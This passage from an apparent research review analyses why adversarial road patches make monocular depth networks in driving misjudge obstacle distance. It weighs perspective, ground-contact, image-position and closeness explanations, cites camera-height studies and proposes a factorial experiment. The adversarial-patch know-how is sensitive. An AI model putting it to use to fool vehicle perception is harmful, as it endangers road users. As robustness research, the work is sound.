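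If the road patches still worked, the two main explanations would be that the network uses the road as a separate source of information, or that the training protects only against changes inside an obstacle's outline. An equally large and close patch off the road, a control missing from the location test by Liu and colleagues, would help to separate them. If the network resisted that patch but not the road patch, this would support road dependence, while failing against both would point to the limits of the training.

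Obstacle training could make road patches more effective. It repeatedly corrupts the object's surface and leaves the surrounding road clean, so the network could reduce its training error by relying more on the surroundings. However, if the objects were pasted at the wrong height, their ground contact points would mislead the network, and training might weaken that reliance. Repeating the training with objects pasted at the correct height would show whether height affects the result.

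## Competing explanations for the sensitivity to road surfaces

At least four explanations could account for the strong effect of road patches on the predicted distance of obstacles. Three involve something the network has learned from driving images. The fourth is that the effect comes mainly from how the patches were laid out, an explanation that would apply equally to other surfaces.

### Perspective and known width

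Liu and colleagues compare the lane to the guide lines in a drawing, because everything on or beside it follows the same perspective. They also treat the lane's constant width as a scale that a network can use to work out an object's real size and, from that, its distance.

The argument is stronger when written as equations. Suppose an obstacle appears h pixels tall, and the lane at its base is w pixels wide and W metres wide in reality. The obstacle's real height is then H = hW/w. Substituting this into the size relation, Z = fH/h, gives

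Z = fW/w

Because the obstacle's apparent height cancels out, the network can estimate distance using only the width of the lane at the obstacle's base. Shrinking a pasted car does not change that width, so it should not change the estimated distance, and van Dijk and de Croon observed that it did not. Their result is evidence against the network using familiar car sizes, but it is compatible with the network using lane width.

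Lane edges could also matter because they converge at the horizon and so show which image row it is in. A patch that hides or distorts the edges might therefore disrupt the network's estimate of scale, of the horizon's position, or of both. The patches in the AdvRM study were as wide as the lane, so their sides ran along its edges.

### A disturbed ground contact point

MonoDepth, the 2017 network in the pasted-car experiments, relied on an obstacle's lower edge to estimate its distance. Van Dijk and de Croon did not test patches, so applying this finding to road patches is an inference.

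A patch that meets the base of an obstacle replaces the strip of road where a shadow would normally fall. The patch could weaken the edge there, and the network might then mistake a higher edge, such as the top of a bumper, for the bottom of the obstacle. A higher ground contact point in the image implies a greater distance, so the obstacle would seem farther away. If the network found no bottom edge, it might assign road depths to the area, as MonoDepth did with the fridge and the dog.

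### A prior tied to image position

In a dataset recorded from one car, the lower middle of nearly every image contains road, and the road in a given pixel row lies at nearly the same distance from one image to the next. *GenDepth* points out that training on such images does not require a network to infer the camera's height, tilt or focal length. The network can learn the link between row and distance directly.

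The network could then treat the part of the image that usually contains road as a reliable reference. Training images would rarely contain elaborate patterns there, so training would do little to constrain the network's responses to them, and an attacker could exploit those responses more easily. Under this explanation, the network is sensitive to that part of the image whatever it contains.

Combining several driving datasets might not remove such a prior. *GenDepth* lists average camera heights of 1.51 m for nuScenes, 1.55 m for KITTI-360, 1.56 m for DDAD, 1.65 m for KITTI and 1.68 m for Argoverse. Only Waymo, at 2.12 m, is clearly different. A network could also learn a separate prior for each dataset. If only one dataset contained snow, for example, the network could apply that dataset's camera prior whenever it detected snow.

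People seem to use a similar expectation. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which people wearing prism glasses judged distance from the angle below eye level, where they expected the horizon to be, rather than from the angle below the visible horizon.

### Closeness to the obstacle

AdvRM's road patch touched the obstacle and narrowed with distance, while the patch to the right was a rectangle separated from the obstacle. In a convolutional network, the prediction for each pixel depends mostly on a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. A patch that touches an obstacle lies within the receptive fields of many of the obstacle's pixels, so it should influence their predictions more than a distant patch would, whatever surface the patches are on.

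Closeness should matter less for transformers, but a network that can use distant pixels may still give more weight to nearby ones.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares what the explanations predict when one condition changes. Predictions about a patch's effect assume that researchers optimise a new patch after each change.

| Change | Perspective | Ground contact | Image position | Closeness |
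|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch moves along the road, away from the obstacle | Effect remains while the patch disrupts the lane edges | Effect drops sharply | Effect remains while the patch is in the usual road area | Effect fades as the gap grows |
| Lane edges change, but the contact area does not | Predicted distance changes | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Grass or an indoor floor replaces the road | Effect drops unless there are other parallel lines | Effect remains | Effect remains in the same part of the image | Effect remains |
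| Camera height changes | Distances based on lane width stay correct | Distances are wrong if the network has memorised the height | Distances are wrong, and the sensitive area stays in the same rows | Effect depends only on the gap in the image |
| Training images come from many camera positions | Effect remains | Effect remains | Effect drops | Effect remains |

The prediction about camera height follows from Z = fW/w, which does not contain the height, whereas the ground contact relation does.

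### Tests with a changed camera

*GenDepth* tested the effect of changing one camera property at a time in the CARLA simulator. Changing the camera's height made the predicted depth of the ground and the objects on it less accurate, although the outlines of objects remained correct. If networks measured distance by lane width, they should still have predicted the right distance in this test.

In another test, the researchers increased the horizontal focal length from 1,824 to 2,400 pixels, which stretches the image sideways and makes the lane appear 32% wider. A network that relied on lane width would place obstacles 24% too near. Accuracy did not fall, although it did when they increased the vertical focal length by the same proportion.

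Both results count against lane width as this network's main measure of distance. The network might still use the row where the lane edges meet to find the horizon, as the perspective explanation also proposes. Stretching an image sideways does not change that row, so the results do not rule this out. *GenDepth* also reports some errors that losing the vertical position cue does not explain, so the network probably used other cues too.

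In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied camera height in 3D object detection, which estimates an object's position and dimensions instead of a full depth map. They trained a detector called GUP Net on CARLA images from one camera height and tested it at two others.

| Camera height relative to training | Average precision | Average precision with the correct depth supplied | Mean depth error |
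|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m lower | 9.5% | 34.8% | +0.53 m |
| Unchanged | 53.8% | 70.0% | +0.03 m |
| 0.76 m higher | 7.2% | 39.0% | −0.63 m |

Supplying the correct depth raised precision at the new camera heights more than any other single correction. The errors are in the direction expected if the model had memorised a link between image row and distance. When the camera is lower, the point where an object meets the ground appears higher in the image, so the object seems farther away.

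However, the errors are much smaller than they would be if GUP Net relied entirely on such a link. In that case, if the original camera height were 1.65 m, it would estimate the distance to a car 20 m away as about 35 m from the lower camera and 14 m from the higher one. Errors in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out in the mean, but GUP Net probably used other cues as well.

Kumar and colleagues also calculated distances from the ground plane using the new camera height. They argue that the errors then have the opposite sign, so averaging the two estimates should cancel much of the error. Their method improved performance at unseen heights by more than 45%, but their proof leaves out a term comparable in size to one it keeps. If the camera rises by Δ, the ground contact point appears y = f(Y + Δ)/Z pixels below the horizon row. Using the new height then gives f(Y + Δ)/y = Z,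 the exact distance.

Their formula instead gives the error of a detector that uses the new height but does not account for the shift in the ground contact point. Kumar and colleagues report the same trend in their experiments, so the detector may locate contact points partly by where they usually appear in the image. That would support the image position explanation.

Networks trained on indoor images also seem to learn such priors. In *Camera Pose Matters*, Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes (2020) trained depth networks on ordinary indoor images and found that they did poorly on images with a more even spread of camera tilts, rolls and heights. These older results suggest that an indoor floor could play the same role as a road, but they do not involve patches. Liu and colleagues leave open whether networks trained indoors depend on the floor in this way.

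### Ground-plane priors built into networks

Some researchers supply the camera's geometry to the network so that it does not have to learn a fixed link between a pixel's row and its distance. *GEDepth* (2023) calculates the depth of the ground at each pixel from the camera parameters and combines the result with the image. *GenDepth* also gives the network the depth at which each pixel's line of sight would meet flat ground. It trains on KITTI images and on simulated images from camera heights between 1.0 and 2.2 m.

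*GenDepth* had an average relative error of 12.1% on DDAD, a driving dataset it was not trained on, compared with 37.8% for Monodepth2 trained on KITTI. This suggests that overfitting to one camera caused much of Monodepth2's error, although *GenDepth* also had a different architecture and used simulated training data.

Koledić and colleagues built the ground contact relation into their network's output. For each pixel, the network predicts the image row where the point on the ground directly below would appear, and the camera parameters convert that row to a distance. They trained both this network and *GEDepth* on KITTI. On KITTI's test images, the two networks' errors were almost identical, at 5.7%. On another driving dataset, DrivingStereo, the error was 18.3% for *GEDepth* and 10.4% for their network.

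*GEDepth* was especially weak on pixels outside the road, including those of safety-critical objects. Evidently, the network needed both the depth of the road and a way to connect each object to the ground beneath it. If ordinary networks make a similar connection, a road patch could disrupt it without changing the predicted depth of the road.

Koledić and colleagues also trained separate networks to use either vertical position or object size. When they trained on one of five driving datasets and tested on another, vertical position gave the lower relative error in 13 of the 20 combinations. It was the better cue close to the camera, while size was better at middle distances. Using ground contact should therefore help a network estimate the depth of an obstacle 12 m away, as in the AdvRM tests, but this does not prove that ordinary networks use it.

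These studies measured ordinary accuracy, not resistance to patches. If reliance on image position explains why road patches work, networks trained with varied camera geometry should resist these patches better than networks trained with one camera.

### Tests with patches

The patches above and to the right of the obstacle had a weak effect. This fits all four explanations, because neither patch covered the lane edges, the obstacle's base or the usual road area, and the patch on the right was separated from the obstacle. The result would count against closeness only if the patch above touched the obstacle, and Liu and colleagues do not report that it did.

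The gap test distinguishes the explanations slightly better. A gap weakened the effect on MiDaS and Depth Anything, which is consistent with ground contact and closeness, although the obstacle's greater distance from the camera may also have contributed. The effect on GLPN weakened less, which perspective or image position explains more easily. Different networks may therefore be sensitive to the road for different reasons.

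Ground contact does not easily explain the largest effects. For a car at 12 m to appear to be at 30 m, its apparent ground contact point would have to rise by 59 pixels in a full-size KITTI image, about two thirds of the car's height. A shift from 12 m to 15 m would require a rise of only about 20 pixels, so a misplaced lower edge is a more plausible cause of small shifts than of large ones.

The network might instead miss the car completely and predict the depth of the road behind it. If the car is 1.5 m tall and 12 m away, a line of sight through its middle would meet the road at 22 m, and one just over the roof would meet it at 132 m. The depth error would therefore grow steeply from the bottom of the car to the top, and predicted depth would increase by more than 50% over about 63% of the rear. AdvRM, apparently on Monodepth2, produced an increase that large over 89% of the obstacle.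 The patches seem to have done more than hide the base, which is possible because the optimisation rewarded an even change across the obstacle.

The explanation based on image position has a similar problem. On a flat road, the farthest thing a camera can see at any row below the horizon is the road itself, so a strong position prior should make a model less likely to place the base of an obstacle beyond the road's distance at that row. The prior may explain why the road region matters, but the patch still has to override it.

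In the π-Jack tests, which used whole objects, a clump of grass affected a bush that it did not touch in the image, which suggests that closeness is not essential. Zheng and colleagues attribute such effects to perspective, and they also suggest that vehicles and traffic signs were hard to attack partly because roads have many perspective cues. Perspective could in principle explain both vulnerability and resistance, but only if the explanation specifies in advance which lines should help the network and which should mislead it.

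### How several explanations can hold together

The explanations overlap because they can apply to different parts of the same calculation. Let b be the row of the ground contact point and r the horizon row, both counted from the top of the image. The ground contact relation is then

Z = fY/(b − r)

A network could find b from the obstacle's lower edge, r partly from the lane edges and partly from what it learned in training, and the camera height Y entirely from what it learned in training. MonoDepth partly corrects for camera tilt, which is consistent with such a mixture. Closeness would affect how easily a patch could disturb each part of the calculation.

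When the physical lane width and camera height are constant, the ratio w/(b − r) is fixed, so the lane's width in the image also gives the same information about depth as vertical position. Accuracy on ordinary KITTI images therefore cannot show which of the two cues a network uses.

In the formula, an error in b affects the depth of one obstacle, while an error in r affects the depth of everything that the network places by ground contact. If a patch lowered the estimated horizon row by 10 pixels, a car 12 m away would appear to be about 13.3 m away, and one 30 m away would appear to be about 40 m away. A simple first test would therefore be to check whether the patch also changes the estimated depths of other cars.

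### Why a shared region need not mean shared features

All the networks were found to be sensitive to the road, yet road patches fail to transfer between them. These findings are compatible because two networks can respond strongly to the same pixels in different ways.

Suppose a patch changes the brightness of only two pixels, by p and q. One network's predicted distance changes by p + q, and another's by p − q. Both networks are equally sensitive to both pixels, so their saliency maps, which discard the signs, are identical. A patch that brightens both pixels by 1 changes the first network's prediction by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged.

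The mismatch becomes more likely as the number of pixels grows. If two networks had unrelated patterns of sensitivity over 10,000 colour values, a patch optimised for the first would typically affect the second about 1% as much as a patch optimised for the second would. This assumes that both networks respond linearly, which real networks do only for small changes.

The failure of optimised patterns to transfer between networks is weak evidence against a shared depth cue. Two networks could both use the point where an object meets the ground but detect it with different internal features, and a pattern could exploit the features of only one of them.

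### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could vary three factors independently. Each has two settings, which gives eight combinations.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Patch location | On the road in front of the obstacle | Upright beside the obstacle, raised clear of the road |
| Contact with the obstacle | Touching | Separated by a fixed gap in the image |
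| Lane edges | Unaltered | Redrawn to meet 10 pixels lower |

All patches would cover the same number of pixels and have the same outline in the image. Touching patches would share the same length of boundary with the obstacle. To create the gap, the researchers would move the patch, not the obstacle, so that the obstacle's distance from the camera stayed constant. Computer-generated scenes would suit these changes best.

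The road patch would stay inside the lane and leave the lane edges visible. A separate edit would redraw those edges without changing the patch or the obstacle's base. If a network found the horizon row only from the lane edges, this edit should make it estimate that a car 12 m away is about 13.3 m away, even without a patch.

The researchers would put equal effort into optimising a separate patch for each combination, tune the settings separately for each location, and test the patches in scenes not used for optimisation. Each combination would also need an ordinary pattern with similar contrast as a control. Repeating the optimisation several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

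| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Redrawn lane edges change the distance without a patch, and road patches do little when the edges are unaltered | Perspective |
| Only road patches touching the obstacle's base have a large effect | Ground contact |
| Road patches work equally well with or without a gap, regardless of the lane edges | Image position |
| Touching patches work equally well on and off the road, while separated patches do little | Closeness |

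The third result would need a follow-up, because the network might be responding to the road's texture rather than its position in the image. Replacing the road with grass in the same part of the image would test this. If new patches on the grass worked as well as those on the road, position would be the better explanation.

The results will probably show a mixture of effects, so the analysis should compare the factors by which the patches multiply the predicted distance. Suppose a patch that is off the road and doesn't touch the obstacle has no effect. Moving it onto the road multiplies the distance by 1.2, and making it touch the obstacle off the road multiplies the distance by 1.5. If the two effects are independent, a patch that is on the road and touches the obstacle should multiply the distance by 1.8. A much larger factor would suggest that contact at the obstacle's base has an additional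 effect, as the ground contact explanation predicts.

The experiment should include Monodepth2, because AdvRM used it to compare locations, along with a transformer and a newer metric model. Existing models differ in architecture as well as training data, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of varied training data. Researchers could isolate it by training the same network twice on simulated driving images, once with a fixed camera and once with many camera heights and tilts. If road patches had a smaller advantage in the second version, that would support the image position explanation.
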